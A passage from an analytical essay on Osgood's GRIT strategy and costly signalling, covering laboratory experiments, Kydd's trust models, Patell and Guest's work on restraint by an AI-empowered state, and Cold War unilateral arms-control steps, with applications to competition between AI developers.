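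The real players' behaviour toward each other was less encouraging. Some used the inspections to deceive, and others attacked first out of fear, even when the attack had almost no chance of succeeding.

### Lindskold's experiments on announced conciliation

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested something closer to Osgood's full procedure. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. The opponent followed one of four strategies:

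- GRIT, with a general statement of intent, an announcement of each choice and some retaliation against exploitation
- competition, with announcements that it used to deceive
- tit-for-tat, without any messages
- cooperation in half of the rounds, as a control

GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three strategies, from groups as well as from individuals. The result for groups matters for arms races, because earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals and sometimes less cooperative. But in the last ten rounds, all four programmed opponents cooperated every time without announcing it, and GRIT's advantage disappeared before those rounds ended. By then, the players seem to have been responding more to the opponent's recent moves than to its earlier promises.

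In a second experiment, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, 1983) sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. Each person faced an opponent that cooperated half the time for ten rounds. For the next ten, the opponent used GRIT, played tit-for-tat, or cooperated every round without announcing it. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

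Constant cooperation therefore did not win people over when it followed ten erratic rounds without explanation. Tit-for-tat may have been less effective because the trial's ten rounds gave players little time to notice that their opponent was copying them. The competitors also thought people in general were more competitive and untruthful than the cooperators did. Some of them may have competed because they expected others to, which would make them more like frightened but trustworthy actors than opportunists. A true opportunist could also have cooperated with GRIT for a while because it expected more rounds.

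### Which rules the experiments tested

Lindskold's GRIT differed from his tit-for-tat both in what the opponent did and in what it said, so his results cannot show which difference mattered. Betz (1991) tested the two separately in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*. Forty men and 40 women played a game with six levels of armament against a simulated opponent that used GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without messages. GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with messages produced the most. Messages also made players less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent. These results are the best evidence for Osgood's rule about announcements.

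Researchers have also varied retaliation on its own. In one experiment, a programmed opponent answered a player's penalty with an equal penalty, a 5-point penalty, a 20-point penalty, or no penalty, and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Equal retaliation at first led to more cooperation than the 5-point or 20-point penalties, but not significantly more than no retaliation. Its advantage soon faded, presumably because the opponent kept cooperating even when players exploited its promises.

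The remaining rules have much less evidence to support them. A prisoner's dilemma with two choices cannot include steps that grow in risk. Betz used six levels, which allowed such steps, but did not test them separately. None of these games let a player make a concession in one field and receive a response in another. Lindskold and Betz also did not isolate the effect of keeping to a schedule or of persisting through a long silence. In most of the games, players had little need to check each other's moves, because the experimenter reported each one accurately.

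In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed laboratory studies and studies of relations between states. He concluded that a policy of general reciprocity usually works if unilateral initiatives are added to break deadlocks. GRIT and tit-for-tat may therefore be complementary, with GRIT used to end a deadlock and reciprocity used afterward. But combining them in a single strategy may not help. In a later experiment, in which 120 players played a six-choice game, the combination did no better than ordinary GRIT.

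### Exploitation and late discovery

Critics of unilateral steps object that a rival can accept each concession, give nothing in return and wait for the next one. Betz's results partly support this objection. Players cooperated more with the GRIT opponent than with the tit-for-tat opponent, but they also exploited it more often, and Betz concluded that the strategy might need changes to prevent this.

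Osgood replied that nuclear weapons, by preserving a country's capacity to retaliate, give it a secure base from which to take limited risks. If a country can still devastate an attacker after every step it takes, a rival that cheats gains a small concession but cannot win a war. This answers the fear of conquest well but does less about petty cheating, because no rival will believe that a government would start a nuclear war over a few extra bombers. For such breaches, the initiator has to rely on withdrawing the concession.

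A side that keeps its ability to strike can also keep its rival afraid, and the surprise attacks in Pilisuk's game show that frightened players do not always weigh their chances.

Withdrawing the concession works well if the initiator discovers the breach before its next step. Suppose the initiator takes one of ten equal steps toward full restraint each month, while the rival claims to match them but secretly races. The initiator loses at most 0.3 if it discovers this within a month, but 1.8 if discovery takes six months, which is well over half of what it would lose through full restraint against a racing rival.

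Delay also makes cheating more attractive. An opportunist that matched all ten steps would gain 1 in total. If it cheats, it gains 0.2 a step until the initiator finds out and stops, so it gains more by cheating from the start if discovery takes more than five steps. Even when discovery is faster, it gains by cheating near the end, when it has little future cooperation left to lose.

The initiator can protect itself by checking the other side's response to each step before taking the next. If each check takes six months, the initiator again loses only 0.3 from a single undetected breach, but the ten steps take about five years.

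The harm from discovering a breach late also depends on what the initiator has kept in reserve. A hidden fleet of nuclear submarines can deter an attack as well ten months into a breach as at the start, unless the rival has used the time to build a defence against it. An AI company may have no comparable reserve. If it can retaliate only by racing again, it can stop losing ground once it discovers the breach, but it cannot recover the months in which its rival raced alone.

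## What a concession reveals about the side that makes it

A rival that matches a step may be trustworthy, or it may be an opportunist waiting for a chance to gain more. Andrew Kydd, whose work on trust Askell and colleagues drew on, worked out when an observer can tell the difference. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) treats a concession as a costly signal, an act that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would be unwilling to take it. Its central result is that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

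### The separation condition

Suppose a concession would win the rival's full trust, so that the rival held back from then on. In the base example, a trustworthy actor would gain 1 from this by holding back too, and an opportunist would gain 2 by racing ahead. If making the concession lowers both actors' payoffs by 0.5, both make it. At 1.5, only the opportunist does, which is the reverse of what the rival needs. At 2.5, neither does. Any equal loss large enough to deter the opportunist therefore also deters the trustworthy actor.

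A concession separates the trustworthy actor from the opportunist only if the trustworthy actor loses less than 1 by making it and the opportunist loses more than 2. Giving up something useful mainly for exploitation can do this. For example, a country that only wants to defend its own coast may lose just 0.3 by scrapping its landing craft, while one that planned to use them in several invasions may lose 2.3, which is more than it could gain from its rival's trust.

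If scrapping the craft only removed the country's power to exploit this one rival, even an opportunist might agree, since it could still get the payoff of 1 from mutual restraint. The rival would then learn little about the country's character but would have less to fear.

### The size of the first step

Kydd's model has two rounds. Both sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and then choose again. The payoffs in the first round are a fraction or a multiple of those in the second. An opportunist gives up more than a trustworthy actor does by cooperating in the first round, because the opportunist passes up an immediate chance to exploit the other side.

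If the belief in the base example is 0.6 and the first round is worth 80 percent of the second, a trustworthy actor that holds back expects to lose 0.48 in the first round. It also has a 60 percent chance of finding a trustworthy partner and gaining 1 in the second, so its expected net gain is 0.12. An opportunist that holds back expects the same loss of 0.48 and also forgoes the 0.96 it could expect from racing at once. Its total expected sacrifice is 1.44, but fooling the other side would bring it only 1.2 on average in the second round. The opportunist therefore races immediately, which reveals that it is an opportunist.

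With these numbers, the first round separates the two types if it is worth between two-thirds and 100% of what the second round is worth. If it is worth less, the opportunist prefers to behave well and exploit its partner later. If it is worth more, even the trustworthy actor will not take the risk.

In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argues that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020). States that strongly mistrust each other just need to start smaller.

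That conclusion depends on the payoffs. In the version Yoder and Haynes use, full trust is worth the same to both types, and some size of first step always separates the two types. In the base example, full trust is worth twice as much to the opportunist, and no first step separates them once trust falls below 0.5. At a trust level of 0.4, for example, a trustworthy actor will risk a first round worth at most 29 percent of the second, but an opportunist will keep pretending to be trustworthy until the first round is worth 36 percent of the second.

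A good test can also reveal that the other side is untrustworthy. Kydd argues in his book that most of the mistrust at the start of the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

### What small steps reveal

Osgood's procedure starts with much smaller steps than these. If the first step is worth a tenth of full restraint, and the belief is again 0.6, an opportunist gives up 0.18 by holding back and may gain 1.2. Such a step is safe for the initiator, but a rival's matching step is poor evidence of good faith.

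If every opportunist matched the initiator's step, the initiator's belief that the other side is trustworthy would stay at 0.6. It would refuse to go further, and the opportunists would gain nothing by pretending. In Kydd's model, as Yoder and Haynes describe it, opportunists facing low stakes and low trust therefore cooperate only some of the time, and trustworthy actors respond with trust only some of the time. Half of all opportunists would have to refuse the step for a single match to raise the belief from 0.6 to the threshold of 0.75.

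A defender of GRIT can reply that no single step has to establish enough trust by itself. Suppose that trustworthy rivals match every step and that one in five of the remaining opportunists drops out each time. The belief that the rival is trustworthy then rises from 0.6 to about 0.65 after one matched step, 0.70 after two, just under 0.75 after three and 0.79 after four, which is enough for full restraint.

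This works only if opportunists keep dropping out. Suppose instead that one opportunist in five is impatient and the other four will wait for a large prize. The impatient ones drop out at the first step, and after that the belief stays at 0.65 however many steps of the same size follow. To expose the patient ones, the initiator has to risk more by offering something more tempting.

### Kydd's model in the laboratory

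Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and gave each player either a trustworthy actor's payoffs or an opportunist's. Players knew their own type, but they knew only the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth of those in the second round to twice those in the second round. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

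Cooperation was better evidence of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 percent of players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. But trustworthy players became less willing to cooperate as the stakes rose, so pairs of them did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

But trustworthy pairs did much worse than the theory predicts. Even at the most favourable stakes, both members cooperated in the second round only slightly more than 40 percent of the time. When initial trust was high, the best figure was 54 percent, where the model predicts 100. When initial trust was low, trustworthy pairs failed 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes. Initial mistrust therefore mattered more than Kydd's argument implies.

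Many trustworthy players were too suspicious, and 43 percent defected in conditions where cooperating first was the better choice given how people actually played. With high trust and a first round worth 60 percent of the second, defecting first earned an average of $0.65, compared with $0.91 for cooperating. The players who defected also judged their partners less accurately. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, while those who cooperated were right 79 percent of the time. Officials may read signals better than students do, but Yoder and Haynes do not think that is obvious. If officials are no better, an honest concession can fail even when it is the right size.

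### Rivals who behave well while they are weak

A concession is also harder to interpret when the side making it is growing stronger. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state has good reason to cooperate whatever its intentions, because open hostility could provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. That reason disappears once the state is strong enough. In the early 2000s, for example, China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but some observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid containment while its economy grew.

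The two-round example shows why weakness hides intentions. The opportunist revealed itself because holding back meant giving up an expected 0.96. If it is so weak in the first round that racing would bring it only a tenth of that, it loses about 0.58 in total by holding back. It still hopes to gain 1.2 later, so it holds back to hide its intentions.

An AI company in third place that calls for a pause may give up very little, since a pause could be its best chance to catch up. The same call from the leader is better evidence of good faith, unless the leader expects to become much stronger.

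Yoder describes two possible remedies. The stronger side can oppose a rising rival to a limited extent whatever the rival does, so that pretending no longer wins full acceptance. Or it can withdraw from a region and see how the rival uses its new freedom. But limited opposition also falls on trustworthy rivals, and withdrawal gives a real opportunist something to take.

Honest signals often require a sacrifice too. Even a peaceful country becomes more exposed to third countries when it cuts its army, and in the base example a trustworthy actor will not accept a loss of more than 1 to gain its rival's trust. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, sees a similar difficulty for AI developers. They can send signals that require little sacrifice without changing much of what they do, but signals that require a large one may be incompatible with staying competitive.

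Yoder's last objection applies to Osgood's advice to spread concessions over many fields. Kydd suggests that two states might build trust with a trade treaty before attempting a security treaty. But the states' goals may be compatible on trade and incompatible on security, and a government that lifts a trade ban may only want the trade. An opportunist also has an incentive to blame its hostile acts on matters its rival cares little about.

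Uncertainty can sometimes make signals more reliable. *Offsetting Uncertainty*, by Haynes and Yoder, models cases in which the receiver's preferences determine what counts as cooperation and neither side knows the other's preferences. An opportunist can't easily fake agreement with a rival whose preferences it doesn't know. The public release of a powerful AI model might be such a case, since one rival could welcome it as sharing and another could condemn it as reckless.

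### Costs that bind a stronger state

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the theory of costly signals to ask how a United States that may be about to gain overwhelming power from AI could convince rivals that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. Rivals who feared this might attack first. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost and add "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to do what rivals fear.

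| Measure | When the cost falls | Example | Effect on an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only after a breach | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish a leader for breaking | Deters it if the penalty exceeds the gain from a breach |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens later | Money spent on making AI systems follow rules | None, since it can pay and still exploit |
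| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Continued spending on the same research | None, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | A deposit held by a third party | Deters it if the deposit exceeds the gain from a breach |
| Foreclosure guarantee | No penalty needed | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Removes the opportunity |

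Sunk and installment costs don't show that a state is peaceful. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will give up at least as much to look peaceful.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work without revealing whether an actor is trustworthy. If the opportunist in the base example would forfeit a deposit of 1.5 by racing, then racing leaves it with 0.5, which is less than it gets from mutual restraint, so it holds back. It would make the same deposit as a trustworthy actor and keep the same promise. In Patell and Guest's model, these measures separate the two types only if an aggressive state would rather fight now than hold back later.

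The penalty for breaking a public pledge may be too small. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the country. Their example of a deposit is a large stock of AI chips that the United States keeps in another jurisdiction and uses remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An American government strong enough to overpower its rivals might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

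### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest call one of the two obstacles that AI makes worse the power shift problem. A penalty that is large enough today may be too small once AI has made exploitation far more valuable. If the prize in the base example grew from 2 to 10, a deposit of 1.5 would no longer deter the opportunist, and the deposit would have to exceed 9. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

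The type shift problem is that intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may want different things once they are able to dominate a rival. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from a preventive attack only if the chance that a peaceful state turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If war would do the rival 10 units of harm and domination 100, it does better to attack when that chance is above 10 percent, even if it is certain that today's leaders mean well. A side with a trust threshold of 0.75 would likewise race if it saw more than a 25 percent chance of such a change.

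Reassurance does not have to be complete, however. Rivals may doubt that AI can deliver overwhelming power, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that its lead will last. If they do, Patell and Guest argue, modest measures could keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. Continuing diplomacy can also renew assurances as governments change.

### From using AI to developing it

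Patell and Guest study restraint in using powerful AI and deliberately leave out the choice not to develop it, but much of their analysis applies to that choice too. A laboratory that spends heavily on safety research to win a rival's trust has paid a sunk cost, which an opportunist could also pay. A deposit that the laboratory would lose by breaking an agreed pause could hold it to the pause whatever its character. Type shift also matters, because a company's next chief executive or owner may be less cautious than the present one.

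The power shift problem is less severe for restraint in development, as long as no country breaks its promise, even secretly. A country that keeps its promise not to build an overwhelmingly powerful system does not gain the power that would make breaking a later promise so tempting.

But restraint in AI development separates trustworthy actors from opportunists less well than giving up offensive weapons does. In Patell and Guest's model, a peaceful state loses nothing by declining to dominate others. A company that stops training new models loses revenue and may fall behind third parties, however good its intentions. The computing power it leaves idle could have served medicine as well as weapons, so giving it up reveals much less about the company's intentions than scrapping landing craft reveals about a state's.

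A closer equivalent would be a promise to build AI without the skills needed for devastating cyberattacks. Patell and Guest warn that such skills may emerge as a by-product of general progress. A developer would then have to remove or suppress the skills, show rivals that it had done so, and convince them that it was not hiding another system.

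## Unilateral steps in arms control from 1963 to the 1990s

Between 1963 and the early 1990s, the United States and the Soviet Union several times cut weapons or halted tests without waiting for a treaty. The responses varied widely. In 1963 and 1991, the other side reciprocated within days. From 1985 to 1987, the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests, but the United States did not. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but secretly kept developing them.

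### Kennedy's test halt, 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Bunn (2023) writes in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that the Soviet government printed the whole speech in Pravda and Izvestia and stopped jamming the Voice of America so that people could hear it. The Soviet government also stopped testing, without announcing a halt.

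On 15 June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and ministers signed it on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Over the following months each side also announced cuts in military spending, production of fissile material for weapons, and troops in Central Europe. The two sides consulted informally before each announcement, but nobody verified the cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

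The sociologist Amitai Etzioni named the episode in his article "The Kennedy Experiment" and treated it as a test of whether unilateral gestures can reduce tension. In his account, which Clinton St. Quarterly quotes at length, the gestures worked so well that they alarmed the US government, which had started them. The Soviet Union began to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected, an election year was coming, and by autumn the administration wanted no more initiatives.

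Critics have questioned when the episode ended and whether GRIT inspired it. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), also by Bunn, points out that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under President Lyndon Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Sarah Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), which interprets the episode as an example of GRIT, notes that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book. One entry is for a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor, which shows that the book reached the White House but not that Kennedy read it.

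If Bundy was right, a first move can lead the other side to reciprocate even when nobody has planned a follow-up. But the episode would then be poor evidence for Osgood's rules about raising the risk gradually and continuing when the other side doesn't respond, since nobody was following them.

The Soviet response also has other possible explanations. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Moscow was quarrelling openly with China. Both superpowers had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so neither lost much by stopping for a while. Kennedy's team had consulted Soviet officials before the speech, in which he announced that the two countries and Britain had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The talks were therefore not a result of his halt, though it may have helped them.

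The treaty covered the tests that each side could detect. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, while a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections would settle doubtful cases, so they left underground tests out. A critic quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly complained that the treaty ended up legitimizing testing. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

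Both sides also knew how easily a halt in testing could end. They had kept to an informal one from late 1958 until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing "on a monster scale", in the words of Time's *A Degree of Thaw*.

### Gorbachev's test halt and troop cuts, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev took a similar first step, but the United States did not reciprocate. In late July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and would continue the halt if the United States joined in. He extended the halt several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. After an American test on 3 February 1987, the Soviet Union resumed its own on 26 February, almost 19 months after the halt began.

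Gorbachev announced the step in public, repeated it and persisted through a long silence, as Osgood had advised. But he also asked for a particular response, that the United States stop testing. Osgood had warned against specific demands because, as Bunn explains, a suspicious rival will probably think that any of them asks too much. The Reagan administration considered a halt harmful in itself, because it wanted to keep testing to maintain its existing weapons and develop new ones. It said that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. It also doubted that it could verify a ban, and invited Soviet experts to observe an American test instead.

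Verification was becoming easier, however. In July 1986 American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site with the approval of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The project showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitors on its territory, which it had long resisted. The halt may have mattered more for this change than for its effect on American testing.

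Gorbachev's next large unilateral step was harder to dismiss. At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and to withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Altogether, he said, Soviet forces in Europe and the western Soviet Union would be reduced by 10,000 tanks.

An army needs tanks stationed well forward to launch a surprise attack, so removing them made the West safer whatever Gorbachev intended. The West could count the tanks by satellite, and foreign reporters watched the first units leave Hungary in April 1989. Kydd treats concessions like these as costly signals that persuaded Western leaders of Gorbachev's good intentions.

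The American response took almost six months. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, ordered a policy review, and in late May proposed that each superpower limit its troops in Europe to 275,000. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and aircraft. By then communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and the new governments wanted Soviet troops out, so the treaty was not simply a reply to the speech.

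The Soviet economy could instead explain Gorbachev's speech. A government that could no longer afford its army had reason to cut it whether or not anyone reciprocated. An observer in 1989 could reasonably have wondered whether Gorbachev was trustworthy or only short of money, although having fewer tanks made a Soviet attack harder in either case.

Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, report that Moscow declared another testing moratorium in 1991 and that the United States stopped testing in 1992, after Congress had pressed for a halt. Moscow's step was much the same as in 1985, but the result was different. The Cold War was over, and the balance of opinion in Washington had changed.

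### The presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, he promised to eliminate all the ground-launched ones, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and reduce the stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. He would make these cuts whatever Moscow did, but he invited Gorbachev to follow.

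Gorbachev announced largely matching cuts eight days later, on 5 October. Bush added further measures on 28 January 1992, and the next day Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, confirmed and slightly extended the Soviet promises. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calculates that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest numerical reduction in so short a time.

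Bunn and Bidgood both present this exchange as another success for GRIT. It fits Osgood's rules about announcing a step and inviting a response without requiring one, but it was hardly graduated. Bush's first step was enormous, and it followed six years of improving relations and the signing of the START I strategic arms treaty that July.

Bush also had little to lose. The Soviet Union was falling apart after the failed coup of August 1991, and both governments feared losing control of small, portable weapons scattered across its republics. Sokov and Potter report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. With the Cold War ending, the United States had much less use for its own battlefield weapons, and some allies no longer wanted them on their soil. If a state loses nothing by holding back alone, its trust threshold is zero. Bush didn't need to be confident that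 Gorbachev would reciprocate to think the cuts worth making.

Gorbachev matched Bush's cuts partly because he, like Bush, wanted the weapons under control, and perhaps partly because the Soviet Union was too weak to refuse. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington's idea of strategic stability prevailed over Moscow's in START I, although the treaty looked like a compromise.

Small teams prepared the decisions on both sides, which helped both governments move fast. The American military chiefs had proposed eliminating every tactical weapon at sea, which was further than Bush went. Civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles instead, and the United States did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

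The two sides could move quickly because neither said how many weapons it had or let the other check what it did with them. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but Washington was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

The two sides also understood their promises differently. Both had pledged to move certain warheads to "central storage". The Americans meant sites far from the bases where ships, aircraft and missiles were stationed. The Russians meant any site run by the department responsible for nuclear warheads, including some at naval bases.

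Implementation was slow. The United States planned to finish by 1998 and finished in 2003. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 percent and was almost done, but six months later it declared that it did not consider itself bound by the pledges. Sokov and Potter think it nevertheless completed the reductions two or three years later. In 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant".

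A percentage cut is hard to interpret without a starting figure. By one unofficial estimate, the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991, so a 75 percent cut would have left about 5,500. In 2007 a Russian general said that the original pledges had required a cut of only 64 percent, which would have left about 7,900. Outsiders also disagree about how many weapons the two countries removed from service. NTI, an American research organisation, puts the total at perhaps 17,000, while Sokov and Potter put it at 25,000 or more.

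The sharpest dispute concerns warheads for the Russian army's short-range missiles, all of which Russia had promised to eliminate. A general said in 2007 that it had. In 2020 the American government concluded that it had not, citing statements by Russian officers and the army's continued use of missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized that year's official review of arms control compliance for offering little evidence. A later review reached the opposite conclusion about Russia's pledges, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

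Recent figures do not suggest that Russia has secretly rebuilt its non-strategic arsenal on a large scale. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate, with limited confidence, that Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads. In March 2026 the American command responsible for nuclear forces put the number at "up to 2,000". Five or six years earlier it had predicted a significant increase, which has not happened. The 1991 reductions had no inspectors, but they have so far outlasted two treaties that did. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and New START expired in February 2026.

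### Biological weapons and a hidden breach

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He promised that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, and in February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Soviet Union had insisted that any ban also cover chemical weapons, but it dropped this condition in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, with both countries as members.

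The United States had given up a whole class of weapons, the Soviet Union had made a concession in reply, and a treaty had followed. The Soviet Union was nevertheless expanding its biological weapons programme in 1975, when the exchange would have looked to an observer like a model of reciprocity. In 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, which publicly made medicines and vaccines while its scientists secretly developed weapons. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

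The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the same fermentation equipment can produce vaccines or anthrax, and laboratory work is much easier to hide than a tank division.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been breaching the Biological Weapons Convention for about 15 years. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. According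 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the American government still could not conclude in 2019 that Russia had destroyed everything left over from the programme or converted it to peaceful use.

The obvious explanation is opportunism, because Moscow could obtain a weapon that its main rival had given up, with little risk of getting caught. Fear also played some part. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and finding no programme there. Ambition mattered too, because prominent Soviet biologists had used the promise of new weapons to win money for molecular biology, which had suffered badly under Stalin.

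Alibek's account suggests that Nixon's step failed to convince some of the people it most needed to reach. The United States had closed its programme, but a Soviet scientist used to secret laboratories could easily imagine that the work had only moved elsewhere.

The Soviet breach did less damage to the United States than its scale might suggest. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and he gave up the weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did. American nuclear weapons continued to deter an attack throughout the years of deception.

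### Measuring reciprocity across three powers

Individual episodes don't show how often great powers reciprocate in general. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, studied this using event data, which are reports of what governments say and do to each other, scored for cooperation and conflict. Their sources included the Conflict and Peace Data Bank. Their book, *Three-Way Street*, covers about forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

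They compared three ideas about how governments behave. If governments follow bureaucratic routine, a country's past behaviour is the best guide to what it will do next. If governments reciprocate, a country's behaviour should also depend on how its rival has recently treated it. If governments have what economists call rational expectations, they should look ahead and change how they respond when they expect the other side's policy to change.

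Goldstein and Freeman used vector autoregression to separate these. This statistical method predicts each country's behaviour toward each of the others from the past behaviour of all three. They found a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity. They also found that relations between two of the countries could affect the other pairs, though unevenly.

An invented example shows how such a mixture affects the response to a first move. Suppose that a country's friendliness each month equals half its own friendliness the month before plus a fifth of its rival's. Starting from zero, it answers a friendly act worth 10 with an act worth 2. If the rival stops after one month, the exchange fades within a few months. If the rival stays at 10, the country's response rises to 3 in the second month and 3.5 in the third, and approaches 4. Routine delays the full response, which is a reason to persist,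 but even the full response is less than half of what the country receives.

In statistical studies, reciprocity includes hostility, so a threat answered with a threat counts as much as a concession answered with a concession. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues applied similar methods to 12 pairs of countries in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (2001). They found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, but it did not predict whether relations would improve in the long run. Regional states increased their cooperation only where they responded to each other or to the United States, and many that did respond still did not cooperate more.

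### How the cases differ

| Step | What the rival could see | How easily the side could undo it | Time to an answer | What a cheater could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Nearly every test | Within months | Days for gestures, eight weeks for a treaty | Little, since underground tests remained legal |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | All but the smallest tests | Within weeks | None in 19 months | Little from very small tests |
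| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Tanks and divisions leaving | Slowly, once units disbanded | Almost six months | Little from hiding a few units |
| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Some changes in deployment, but not the number of warheads | Quickly for stored warheads, slowly for dismantled ones | Eight days in words, over a decade in deeds | Extra warheads, beside large strategic arsenals |
| Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | American closures, but not Soviet laboratories | Slowly for full production, faster with a defence programme | 16 months for a concession | A class of weapons its rival had given up |

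The only proven large breach occurred where a cheater had the most to hide and could hide it most easily. The dispute over tactical weapons was also about things satellites could not see, such as the contents of a bunker. But even a visible step could go unreciprocated, as Gorbachev's first test halt did.

In 1991 the superpowers exchanged promises in eight days, but Russia probably needed about 16 years to carry out its own. Waiting for proof of compliance before taking the next step would have delayed that step by several presidencies.

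The test halts were safe to try because either side could soon resume testing, but this also made them weak evidence of what either side would do the next year. Disbanding the tank divisions was better evidence because it was harder to reverse, but it also weakened the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe as its control there was failing.

All of these steps concerned things the initiator could largely do without, and none affected the missiles that each side relied on for survival. Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection to GRIT that good behaviour on minor matters need not carry over to larger ones. After 1963 the Soviet Union kept to the test ban but built more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

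### Invitations that failed

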